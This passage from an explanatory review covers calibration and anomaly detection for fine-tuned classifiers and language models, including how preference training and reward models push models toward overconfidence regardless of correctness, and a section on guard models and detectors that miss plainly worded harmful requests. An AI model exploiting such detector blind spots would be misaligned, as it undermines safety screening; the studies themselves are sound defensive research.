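| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 5.7% | 8.0% |
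| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 4.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 6.2% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 10.3% | 22.3% |

On average, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. Formatting the question as a chat, as users do, added another 2.7 points of ECE. The increase in ECE ranged from 2.2 points for the larger Llama model to 32.2 for the smaller Gemma model, and in all three families it was greater for the smaller model.

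The paper's ECE is probably comparable with the usual kind, because its figures fit a calculation on the chosen answer alone. The paper says that it scores the probabilities of all four options, which would make comparison hard, but some of its figures are too high for that. In the chat format, the smaller Gemma was right on 58% of questions and had a Brier score of 0.416. For a model with that accuracy, a Brier score averaged over four options can't exceed about 0.355.

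The training objective is a likely cause of the damage. Pre-training uses log loss, a proper scoring rule, so if a text continues with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time, a model does best by giving A 60%. Preference training rewards the responses that people like. If people prefer A 60% of the time, giving A a probability of $p$ earns an average reward of

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

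which is highest when $p = 1$. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, so the probability doesn't go all the way to 1, but the reward pushes it in that direction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the networks that score responses during this training favoured confident ones whether or not they were correct.

They then repeated the comparison with confidence from other sources. They showed the model each of the four options in turn and asked about it. For the measure called P(True), they took the probability of the token "true" when the model judged whether the option was correct. For the others, the model wrote a percentage or chose a label from "very low" to "very high". These are the ECEs averaged over the six models:

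| Source of confidence | Base | Tuned | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer token | 6.2% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| P(True) | 9.6% | 27.2% | 28.8% |
| Percentage in words | 39.3% | 54.8% | 60.8% |
| Label in words | 34.0% | 45.3% | 50.1% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because in the last three the model rates every option, and three-quarters are wrong. A model that was fully confident in every option would have an ECE of 75% there. But calibration got worse after tuning for every source of confidence, so the result doesn't depend on how the researchers extracted it.

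In the chat format, the model was more confident in an answer when it appeared as the model's own message than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 15.8 points with P(True) and 26.8 with verbal labels. Moving the answer to the user's message before asking the model for its confidence therefore reduced ECE without retraining.

### Tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also affect confidence on other subjects. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 invented authors. Standard fine-tuning raised its accuracy on questions about them from 53.5% to 83.5%. The researchers also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose possible answers include common false beliefs, and prompted it to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Its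 accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 13.9 points after fine-tuning, and its Brier score rose by 14.7 points.

Their remedy, called FINCH, changes the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters. They prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, the main term limiting how much a model forgets in one step is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. FINCH keeps this product roughly constant:

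$$\text{learning rate} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{recent training loss}}}$$

FINCH gives a loss of 4 half the learning rate of a loss of 1, so the model takes smaller steps while its loss on the new material is still high. With FINCH, accuracy on the authors reached 83.3%, TruthfulQA accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, and the Brier score rose by 9.1 points.

FINCH's lower Brier scores don't prove that it protects calibration, because Brier scores also depend on accuracy. If a model always stated 100% confidence, its Brier score would equal its error rate, so losing 13.9 points of accuracy would raise the score by 13.9 points. Forgetting could therefore account for nearly all of the increase after standard tuning, but for no more than about 2.6 of the 9.1 points after FINCH. Measuring ECE or RMS calibration error on the same answers would show whether FINCH protects calibration.

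LoRA, the best-known way to train only a small set of added parameters, still raised the Brier score by 14.9 points. The methods with the smallest increases had mostly failed to learn about the authors.

### A prediction task where tuning helped

RTL.lu, a news site in Luxembourg, lets readers like or dislike one another's comments. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) gave a language model between 3 and 72 of a reader's past reactions and asked it to predict the next one. The model answered 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike. Its confidence was the probability of the token it answered with, rescaled so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 added up to 100%.

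They started from two instruction-tuned models in the Ministral 3 family and fine-tuned them for a single pass through 57,185 examples:

| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's past share of likes | 59.0% | 6.4% |
| Ministral 3B, before | 49.1% | 16.5% |
| Ministral 3B, after | 70.9% | 0.9% |
| Ministral 8B, before | 53.6% | 20.0% |
| Ministral 8B, after | 75.8% | 0.56% |

Before tuning, both models did worse than counting the reader's earlier likes. After tuning, the larger model was indistinguishable from a perfectly calibrated one on this test. With 13,759 test predictions spread evenly over the confidence groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.6% by chance. The larger model's confidence also became more informative, rising from an average of 75% to 78% on right answers and falling from 72% to 66% on wrong ones.

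The test readers were new to the model, but they came from the same site and years as the training readers. Schwager and colleagues didn't test on another site, and they list confidence on out-of-distribution data as an open problem. They also didn't include a base model in the comparison, so part of the gain may have come from undoing instruction tuning's effect on confidence.

### Scores for whole written answers

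A translation or a worked solution has many tokens, so researchers have to calculate a confidence score by combining the tokens' probabilities or comparing several attempts at the same answer. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 such scores on six models and three tasks (English-to-Afrikaans translation, question answering and school mathematics), for a total of 216 combinations.

The paper calls what it measures calibration, but its metric, the *prediction-rejection ratio*, judges only the ranking of answers. The researchers discard answers from the least confident upward and track the average quality of those that remain. If $A$ is the area under that curve, the ratio is

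$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

so a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets 0. Halving every confidence would ruin ECE in a well-calibrated model and leave this ratio unchanged.

Fine-tuning made the ratio worse in 112 combinations and better in 104. The changes were statistically significant in 43 of the 112 and 47 of the 104. The paper concludes that the direction is unpredictable, but the even split may come partly from the signs of the scores. Average token probability is high when a model is confident and average token entropy is high when it is unsure, so the two should rank answers almost identically once one of them is reversed. But the reported changes are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. For BART, a small language model, they are +0.209 and −0.208 on translation, +0.626 and −0.638 on question answering,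 and −0.467 and +0.467 on mathematics. This is what one would expect if high entropy had been counted as high confidence.

Token probability alone shows a clearer pattern. After fine-tuning, its ranking improved for all six models on question answering and five of six on translation, but got worse for four of six on mathematics. These changes are hard to interpret because some models' outputs weren't really attempts at the task before fine-tuning. Between the first and last passes through the data, the ratio fell in 110 combinations, but only two of those falls were statistically significant.

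The length of training still mattered in individual cases. The ratio dropped by as much as 0.290 from one pass to the next, and the best of the 12 scores early in training wasn't always the best later. It also varied with the number of training examples, from 100 to 2,000. Before fine-tuning, one model gave a confidence of 0.39 to the correct answer that lightning can strike twice in the same place. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70.

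### Why the results conflict

| Study | Source of confidence | What the tuning taught | What the test asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and Durrett | Classification layer | A labelled task | The same task | ECE of 1.8% to 2.7% after tuning |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Answer token, P(True), words | Following instructions | General knowledge | ECE up with every source |
| Prashant and colleagues | Percentage in words | Facts about invented authors | Common false beliefs | Brier score up 14.7 points |
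| Schwager and colleagues | Answer token | Predicting likes | The same task | ECE down from 20.0% to 0.56% |

The source of confidence doesn't explain the disagreement. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and Schwager and colleagues both used answer tokens and got opposite results.

Calibration was good when the model was fine-tuned on the task it was tested on, and it got worse when the model was tuned on something else. Tuning on the test task helps because the training data contain the label frequencies that the model's confidence has to match. Readers' reactions, for example, are partly random, so similar inputs appear with both labels, and log loss penalises too much confidence in either one.

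The training objective probably matters too, but these experiments don't isolate its effect. The studies that found good calibration after tuning used log loss on labelled examples, while chat assistants also go through preference training. Log loss alone doesn't ensure good calibration, since standard fine-tuning on the invented authors also used it. Training length may also matter. Schwager and colleagues stopped after one pass, before the model could memorise its examples, and the image experiments suggest that more passes would have raised its confidence faster than its accuracy.

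One way to separate these causes is to fine-tune one base model with log loss on the clinic's messages and save a checkpoint after each pass through the data. Measuring each checkpoint's answer-token ECE on new messages and on MMLU would show the effects of the task and of training length. Repeating the experiment with preference training would show the effect of the objective.

Testing only the base model is a poor substitute for testing the fine-tuned one. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models on nine mixtures of text and checked whether the more confident models remained so after instruction tuning. For models with 240 million parameters, the correlation between confidence before and after tuning averaged 0.87 on commonsense questions but 0.21 on whether one sentence follows from another. For models with a billion parameters, the commonsense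 figure fell to 0.40. Each correlation rests on only nine models, but a developer can't assume that confidence carries over.

### Detecting unfamiliar text without fine-tuning

Developers don't have to use the fine-tuned model as the anomaly detector. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, compared RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning, using distances between the features of texts. The untuned model still needs examples of familiar text to measure distances from, but its parameters don't change. These are the shares of unfamiliar texts missed by the Mahalanobis score when it accepts 95% of familiar ones:

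| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0% | 28.5% |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| News items | News items in other categories | 93.9% | 46.7% |

The untuned model detected unfamiliar texts almost perfectly when they came from another dataset, but it was nearly useless when they came from new categories in the same dataset. Uppaal and colleagues explain the first result by how the features cluster. Pre-training groups texts of the same kind, so newsgroup posts form one cluster and film reviews another. Fine-tuning splits the newsgroup posts into a cluster for each topic, and an unfamiliar text may land in the gaps between them. The same split would help detect new categories, because the untuned model keeps all the newsgroup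 posts in one big cluster.

The zeros are weak evidence about hard cases. Newsgroup posts differ from short sentence pairs in length and layout as well as subject, and those differences may be enough to tell them apart. The third row shows a covariate shift, since both sets are film reviews with the same labels. The fine-tuned model might well have correctly classified many of the reviews that the untuned one flagged.

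In the clinic example, messages containing advertising or computer code are like the first two rows, and a patient's message about a complaint or a lost parcel is like the last. The developers could keep a copy of the original model and use both detectors, but each message would then have to run through two networks. Uppaal and colleagues also found that distance-based detection got worse as fine-tuning continued and accuracy rose, and they suggest stopping early as a compromise.

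### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Another detector uses the probability of the text itself. A language model gives a text a likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares this likelihood in a fine-tuned model with that in the model it started from. Written as an anomaly score, the *likelihood ratio* is

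$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

Fine-tuning on the clinic's messages raises the probability the model assigns to similar messages, so they get low anomaly scores. Other texts score higher because fine-tuning barely changes their probability or lowers it.

The fine-tuned model's likelihood isn't enough on its own, because long texts and rare words lower it whether or not the subject is familiar. Take two invented messages:

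| | Prescription request with a rare drug name | Simple question about parking |
|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood, base | −60 | −40 |
| Log likelihood, tuned | −45 | −42 |
| Anomaly score | −15 | +2 |

The tuned model assigns the prescription request a lower likelihood than the other request. The ratio of the tuned model's likelihood to the base model's reverses this ranking, because the base model gives its rare name an equally low likelihood.

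The base model was trained on a wide range of text, so it also gives a rough estimate of $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$, the term in Bayes' rule that can't be estimated from a model of the familiar data alone. The paper reports that the ratio worked surprisingly well in various settings without further training. The paper also describes using the ratio to decide whether a general or specialised model should answer a question.

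Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, object that the method takes too much computation, since it needs two large models, and that it assumes the base model covers every anomaly. The amount of computation depends on the size of the models, and a clinic with few messages could manage it. The second objection is more serious, because if a message is in a language that neither model has learned, both likelihoods are very low and the difference between them is not very informative. The method also needs a model that still predicts text, so it doesn't work with one whose last layer outputs only five classes.

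### Screening prompts for harm

Companies also fine-tune language models to decide whether a prompt is safe to answer. These *guard models* are classifiers, and both measures apply to them. LlamaGuard, one of the best known, writes "safe" or "unsafe", and a developer can use the probabilities of those two tokens as the model's confidence.

Ganguly and colleagues compared yes-or-no answers with token probabilities on six collections of toxic text. With the yes-or-no answers of a one-billion-parameter LlamaGuard model, catching 95% of the harmful texts meant flagging every safe one, because a detector with only two scores has no threshold between flagging its "yes" answers and flagging everything. With the token probabilities, it meant flagging between 49% and 83% of the safe texts. This shows that the probabilities are better at ranking harmful texts above safe ones. Ganguly and colleagues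 call it an improvement in calibration, but it doesn't show whether prompts rated 90% likely to be unsafe are unsafe 90% of the time.

Calibration would be hard to achieve in use, even for a guard model that was calibrated on its test set. Suppose half of the test prompts were harmful, but only one in 1,000 prompts in use is. If harmful and safe prompts otherwise look the same as in the test, a rating of 90% means the odds that a prompt is harmful are 9 to 1 in the test but about 9 to 999 in use. Fewer than 1% of the prompts with that rating in use would be harmful.

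*Trust The Typical* uses no harmful examples in training. It treats screening as OOD detection, with about 40,000 safe prompts as the familiar data. Three networks turn each prompt into lists of numbers, and the method computes four measures per network of how the prompt relates to nearby prompts. It then fits a model to these 12 measures for safe prompts and flags prompts to which the model assigns low probability. Two of the four measures depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so a prompt's score can change from one batch to another.

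On OffensEval, a collection of tweets, the detector's best version wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe texts while catching 95% of offensive ones, compared with 51.7% for the best existing tool. But the safe texts were instructions to a chatbot, so the detector may have partly been distinguishing instructions from tweets. It did much worse on harmful requests, which look more like ordinary instructions, with best results of 58.5% on HarmBench and 78.5% on BeaverTails.

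Many harmful prompts use typical language, although Ganguly and colleagues argue that they must deviate from it. A plainly worded request for something dangerous can read like any other request. Harmless prompts can also be atypical. On OR-Bench, which contains safe prompts that look risky, the two versions of the method wrongly flagged 22% and 25% of the safe prompts at the same catch rate, while the small LlamaGuard model flagged 15%.

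Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) measured this problem more directly in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. Their detector uses a chat model's internal values at the end of its response, so the score reflects both the prompt and the response. It groups about 206,000 safe examples into clusters and scores a new example by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre, counting only the features that are most often active. Across six chat models, its average AUROC for detecting harmful material ranged from 76% to 94%.

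The researchers then added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the safe examples. The AUROC fell to between 27% and 75%. For three of the six models it was below 50%, meaning the detector tended to rate harmful texts as more normal than harmless ones. The detector had learned what was typical of the safe examples, and the new harmless texts were less typical than the harmful ones.

Chen and colleagues largely solved this problem with a few labels. The harmful texts and the new harmless texts tended to fall into different clusters, so the researchers adjusted the scores cluster by cluster, using labels for 1% of each. The AUROC rose to at least 96% for all six models. However, the adjustment used examples from the same two kinds of harmless text that appeared in the test. To learn how the detector would treat the next unfamiliar subject, a developer should leave at least one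 kind of harmless text out of the adjustment and report the false alarms on it separately.

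## Correcting miscalibrated confidence

Developers who find that a classifier is overconfident can adjust its outputs after training or change how they train it. Adjusting the outputs takes much less computation, and the most common method adjusts them with a single number.

### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* divides every logit by the same number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

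$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, credit the method to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. Here is the effect on an input with logits of 4, 1 and 0:

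| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, $T = 1$ | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Logit divided by 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability, $T = 2$ | 0.736 | 0.164 | 0.100 |

The largest logit is still the largest after the division, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

The skin classifier's developers would proceed as follows:

1. Run the fine-tuned classifier on labelled photographs that they held back from training, and store the logits.
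2. Find the temperature that gives the lowest average log loss on those photographs.
3. Divide the logits of every new photograph by that temperature.
4. Measure calibration again on a test set that played no part in the first two steps.

The second step is an easy search, because log loss has only one minimum as a function of $1/T$. Setting its slope to zero gives

$$\text{average of } z_y = \text{average of } \sum_k p_k z_k$$

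where $y$ is the correct class. At the best temperature, the correct class has the same average logit as the probabilities predict. With an overconfident classifier, the right side is too large at first, and raising the temperature brings it down.

Suppose the classifier gives each of 1,000 held-out photographs 95% for one condition and 1.25% for each of the other four, and is right 84% of the time. The top logit is then 4.33 above the others. The best temperature is 1.42, which reduces the gap to 3.04 and the confidence to 84%. The measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. With only 50 photographs, it would be 5 points, and the corrected confidence could easily be wrong by that much.

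The last step matters because a lower log loss on the held-out data doesn't guarantee a lower calibration error on the test set. In one comparison by Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 5.95% with ordinary training and 8.00% with temperature scaling.

### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and ensembles

*Platt scaling* fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$. For a classifier with two classes, it changes a probability $p$ into

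$$\tilde p = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If $b = 0$, this is temperature scaling with $T = 1/a$. The second number shifts every prediction toward one class, which helps if a classifier overestimates the chance of melanoma in general. It can also change answers. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.3$, a 52% probability of melanoma becomes 45%. (Some papers, including the one by Roschewitz and colleagues, use "Platt scaling" as another name for temperature scaling, so it's worth checking the formula.)

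*Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases as confidence increases, without assuming a formula for it. Suppose the developers sort five photographs by the model's confidence, from lowest to highest, and mark each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so the method replaces both with their average and gets 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

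A staircase can raise confidence at 55% and lower it at 95%, whereas a single temperature moves both in the same direction. But in this example, the top step would give new photographs a confidence of 100% based on two right answers. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits the method's output to between 1% and 99% to prevent such extremes.

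An *ensemble* averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks, which lowers confidence on inputs where the networks disagree. For example, if two networks give eczema 90% and a third gives eczema 30% and psoriasis 60%, the ensemble gives eczema 70%, while the networks' confidences in their own top diagnoses average 80%.

The number of fitted values gives a rough idea of how much data each correction needs:

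| Correction | What developers fit | Labelled data for the correction | Risk of overfitting to that data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | A few hundred examples | Low |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | A few hundred, with enough of both classes | Low |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase with as many steps as the data produce | Preferably thousands | High on small sets |
| Ensemble | Nothing after training | None | None, but every network may be overconfident |

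Ensembles take more computation because developers must train several networks and run all of them on each image. Roschewitz and colleagues found the extra computation worthwhile. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks, whose images included mammograms from different scanners and tissue slides with different stains, and built ensembles of three. The ensembles were better calibrated than single networks on both familiar and shifted images, whichever correction the researchers used.

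Earlier studies disagreed about whether ensembles help, and the order of averaging and temperature fitting may be one reason. Averaging can't raise confidence above the networks' average confidence, but it usually raises accuracy, so an ensemble of already calibrated networks tends to be underconfident. Roschewitz and colleagues found that fitting the temperature after averaging generally gave better calibration on familiar images, while fitting it to each network beforehand was better on shifted ones. The underconfidence may offset some of the overconfidence that a shift causes.

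### What one temperature can't repair

With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. If a wrong "melanoma" answer has higher confidence than a right one before scaling, it will still have higher confidence afterward.

With more than two classes, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one photograph has logits of 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 and another has 4, 2.4, −5, −5, −5. Their confidences are 83.4% and 83.2%, but at a temperature of 2 they are 53% and 67%. The same temperature applies to right and wrong answers, so there is no particular reason to expect the new ranking to separate errors from correct answers better than the old one.

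Other corrections can make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tested label smoothing on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. ECE fell from 21.7% to 9.2%, but AUROC, their measure of this separation, also fell, from 94.0% to 92.1%.

A single temperature also can't correct calibration differences between groups of patients. If the skin classifier is underconfident on light skin and overconfident on dark skin by the same amount, the best temperature may well be 1, and any other value would improve calibration for one group and worsen it for the other. The developers could fit a temperature for each group, but they would need to know each patient's group and have enough labelled photographs of both.

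*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme gap in CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Networks trained on it to recognise blond hair see many blond women but few blond men, and they tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Lowering their confidence on every image would leave them favouring the same wrong answer for these men.

Temperature scaling also cannot fully correct confidence on out-of-distribution inputs. For the photograph of impetigo, the temperature of 1.42 lowers the confidence in eczema from 97% to 89%. No temperature can lower it below 20%, although eczema has no chance of being correct.

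### When the inputs change

A temperature fitted at one clinic can be wrong for photographs of the same skin conditions taken elsewhere. Suppose the skin classifier's accuracy falls from 84% to 70% on a new camera while its logits stay the same. The corrected confidence is still 84%, which is 14 points too high. The right temperature would be 1.94 instead of 1.42, but the developers can't fit it until they have labelled photographs from the new camera.

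*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) is the standard historical reference for this problem. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that corrections fitted after training perform poorly under distribution shift.

Yu and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on ImageNet, on the renderings in ImageNet-R, and on RxRx1's microscope images of cells from new experimental batches. Calibration error was much higher on the two shifted datasets than on ImageNet, and highest on RxRx1. They don't mention fitting a temperature first, so their results are evidence that calibration can worsen under shift, not a test of temperature scaling. RxRx1 is also a different task from ImageNet, so it's hard to say how much of its higher error comes from the shift.

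Even changes in confidence can be a misleading guide to accuracy. One method in ODP-Bench uses the change in networks' average confidence to rank them by accuracy on unlabelled data. Its rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking, was 0.96 on ImageNet-V2, which was intended to repeat ImageNet's collection process. The correlation was only 0.34 on ImageNet-R, and on RxRx1 it was −0.74, so the method tended to rank less accurate networks higher.

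Roschewitz and colleagues found a simple way to improve calibration corrections under shift. They added photographs of textures to the held-out data, about one for every ten familiar images, and fitted the temperature on both. For single networks, this improved calibration on shifted images in all eight tasks, even though textures are unrelated to mammograms or retinas. It worked at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifts, which uses the energy of the logits to choose a temperature for each image.

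The likely reason is that a texture has no correct class, so confident answers to it push the fit toward a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on all images. This helps on shifted images, where the network is usually overconfident, but it can make the network underconfident on familiar ones. Calibration on familiar images got worse in several of the tasks. For ensembles, adding textures often worsened calibration on shifted images too, perhaps because averaging had already lowered confidence enough.

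Fitting with textures also improved calibration under shift for networks fine-tuned from large pre-trained models, although these networks were better calibrated to begin with. A clinic that expects to change cameras might accept slightly low confidence on its current photographs in exchange for this improvement. If it doesn't expect any change, ordinary temperature scaling makes more sense.

### Adjusting the temperature with an anomaly score

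A better correction would lower confidence only on unusual inputs. Mao and colleagues do this by raising the temperature as an input's anomaly score rises, which combines anomaly detection and calibration.

They tested it on a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car, on an indoor track about 20 metres long. A small image network looks at one camera frame and estimates the probability that the car will still be close enough to the centre of the track up to 50 frames later. The correction works as follows:

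1. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, processes recent frames. It learned from normal driving, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar scenes badly. Its average error, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the perception score $\rho$.
2. A second score, $\delta$, measures how unusual the car's behaviour is. It is the Mahalanobis distance, also scaled, of 12 measurements from their normal values. They include how jerky the steering is and how uncertain a model is about what the camera will see next.
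3. The safety network runs on the current frame and eight copies with slightly different contrast, colour and noise. The average of the nine probabilities is $\bar p$.
4. The method divides the log odds of $\bar p$ by a temperature that depends on both scores:

$$T_{\text{eff}} = T_k\, e^{\,w_\rho \rho + w_\delta \delta}, \qquad \tilde p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{eff}}}\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}\right)$$

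The base temperature $T_k$ depends on how many frames ahead the model predicts. Mao and colleagues fit it on normal driving data, then fit the weights $w_\rho$ and $w_\delta$ on a mixture of normal and artificially altered data. Neither weight can be negative, so a higher anomaly score never raises confidence.

For example, with an average probability of 95%, a base temperature of 1.5, a perception weight of 1 and the second score left out, the corrected probability is 88% for a normal frame ($\rho = 0$). For a very unusual frame ($\rho = 1$), the temperature rises to 4.08 and the corrected probability falls to 67%.

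The researchers then drove the car in the dark, with a blurred camera, with disturbances added to the steering and throttle commands, and with delayed or frozen images. None of these problems appeared in the data used to fit the weights, which had other alterations such as fog, frost and mismatched commands. The table gives ECE, averaged over predictions from 5 to 50 frames ahead:

| Correction | Dark | Blur | Steering and throttle | Delay | Mean |
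|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 22.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 27.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 30.5% | 16.6% | 19.4% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Platt scaling | 31.1% | 17.2% | 19.2% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 33.2% | 18.9% | 20.2% | 20.8% | 23.3% |
| Density-aware calibration | 26.6% | 13.6% | 15.2% | 18.1% | 18.4% |
| Anomaly-informed | 16.5% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 12.7% | 11.6% |

Anomaly-informed calibration had 37% less error than density-aware calibration, the best of the older methods, and 47% less than temperature scaling. Isotonic regression did slightly worse than the two simpler corrections, possibly because it had fitted details of normal driving that no longer applied.

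Averaging over altered copies of the image brought the mean ECE down to 16.2% on its own, and adding the perception score reduced it to 11.6%. The behaviour score made no significant difference, even for steering faults. Mao and colleagues explain that a car with faulty steering soon drifts off course, so its camera images become unusual too. Leaving out the behaviour score would also remove the need for its uncertainty estimates, which take up about 80% of the added computing time.

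The corrected network's ECE on normal driving was 12.1%, a large error for a car under ordinary conditions. Mao and colleagues say the method preserves performance there, but they give no corresponding figure for temperature scaling, so it's hard to tell whether normal predictions got worse.

It's also unclear how well the idea would work elsewhere. Density-aware calibration similarly raises the temperature when an image's features are far from those of known images. When Roschewitz and colleagues added it to other corrections, it helped substantially on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue slides, and did little on several other tasks.

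Mao and colleagues assume that inputs with the same original confidence and anomaly scores are about equally reliable, whatever made them unusual. This assumption could fail at the clinic. Photographs from a new camera might get high anomaly scores even if the classifier classifies them accurately, and the correction would then make it underconfident. A photograph of impetigo might look so much like eczema that its anomaly score stays low, and the correction would then barely change the confidence. The car experiment didn't test new classes, since "safe" and "unsafe" still covered every possible outcome.

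### Corrections during fine-tuning

Developers can also discourage overconfidence during training. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with *entropy regularisation*, which adds a term to the training loss that favours spreading probability over the classes. Without correction after training, networks trained from scratch this way had the lowest ECE under shift in seven of the eight tasks. But when the researchers corrected the outputs after training, no special training loss consistently beat the ordinary one.

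Xie and colleagues instead use the network's own earlier predictions. They found that calibration is best early in training or fine-tuning and then gets worse, while accuracy improves only slightly. When they fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B on science questions, accuracy rose from 93.0% at an early step to 93.4% later, but ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%.

The learning-rate schedule may explain part of this. For most of their image networks, they took the early checkpoint from the epoch (pass through the data) at which the learning rate first dropped, and a smaller learning rate often lets a network fit its training examples more closely. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, because they also chose an early checkpoint, at epoch 5, for a vision transformer whose learning rate fell smoothly.

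Simply stopping early would give up some accuracy. Their method, EUA-Cal, keeps training but uses the early network as an anchor:

1. Train with the ordinary loss up to an epoch chosen on validation data, then save the network.
2. Record the probabilities $p^{\text{early}}$ that it gives each training example.
3. Average its features within each class, giving more weight to examples whose correct class got a high probability.
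4. Compare each example's features with these class averages, and turn the similarities into a second set of probabilities, $q$.
5. Train for the full schedule with penalties for moving away from either set.

The loss for one example is

$$L = -\log p_y + \alpha\,D(p^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p) + \beta\,D(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Xie and colleagues recommend values between 0.1 and 0.3 for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Considered separately for each example, this loss is lowest when the probability of the correct class is

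$$p_y = \frac{1 + \alpha\,p^{\text{early}}_y + \beta\,q_y}{1 + \alpha + \beta}$$

With both weights at 0.2, an example that got 99% from both sources has a target of 99.7%, while one that got 60% has a target of 88.6%. Label smoothing would give both examples the same target. EUA-Cal therefore lets the network become very confident about easy photographs but limits its confidence about those that looked ambiguous early on.

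These are some of the results, averaged over three runs:

| Network and test data | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, EUA-Cal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 0.5% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 9.2% | 1.3% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| Pre-trained vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 9.6% | 0.9% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, hard science questions | 17.2% | 3.6% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
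| Llama 3 8B, commonsense questions after tuning on easy science | 25.4% | 12.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% |

In the last row, which tests the corrected model under shift, its confidence was still wrong by more than 12 points on average. The choice of anchor greatly affected calibration. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, ECE rose from 1.3% to 6.2% when Xie and colleagues used a later, more accurate checkpoint as the anchor. For Llama 3 on the hard science questions, the best anchor was the pre-trained model before any fine-tuning, which fits other evidence that tuning can make language models less calibrated.

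Xie and colleagues compare EUA-Cal with many other training methods, but none of their tables includes temperature scaling, so its advantage over the simplest correction is unknown. The advantage could be small on familiar images, since a single temperature often removes much of a network's overconfidence. EUA-Cal might help more with problems that one temperature can't fix, because it treats clear and ambiguous examples differently. It also improved anomaly detection slightly, raising AUROC by an average of 1.3 points over ordinary training. The skin classifier's developers could fine-tune one network with EUA-Cal and another with ordinary training, fit a temperature to each on the same held-out photographs, and check whether the EUA-Cal network still has the lower Brier score on the test set.

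## Setting thresholds and deciding whether to deploy

Once the skin classifier's developers have an anomaly score and a corrected confidence for each photograph, they need a rule for which photographs the classifier may answer by itself. A simple rule has two steps:

1. If the anomaly score is above a threshold, send the photograph to a dermatologist.
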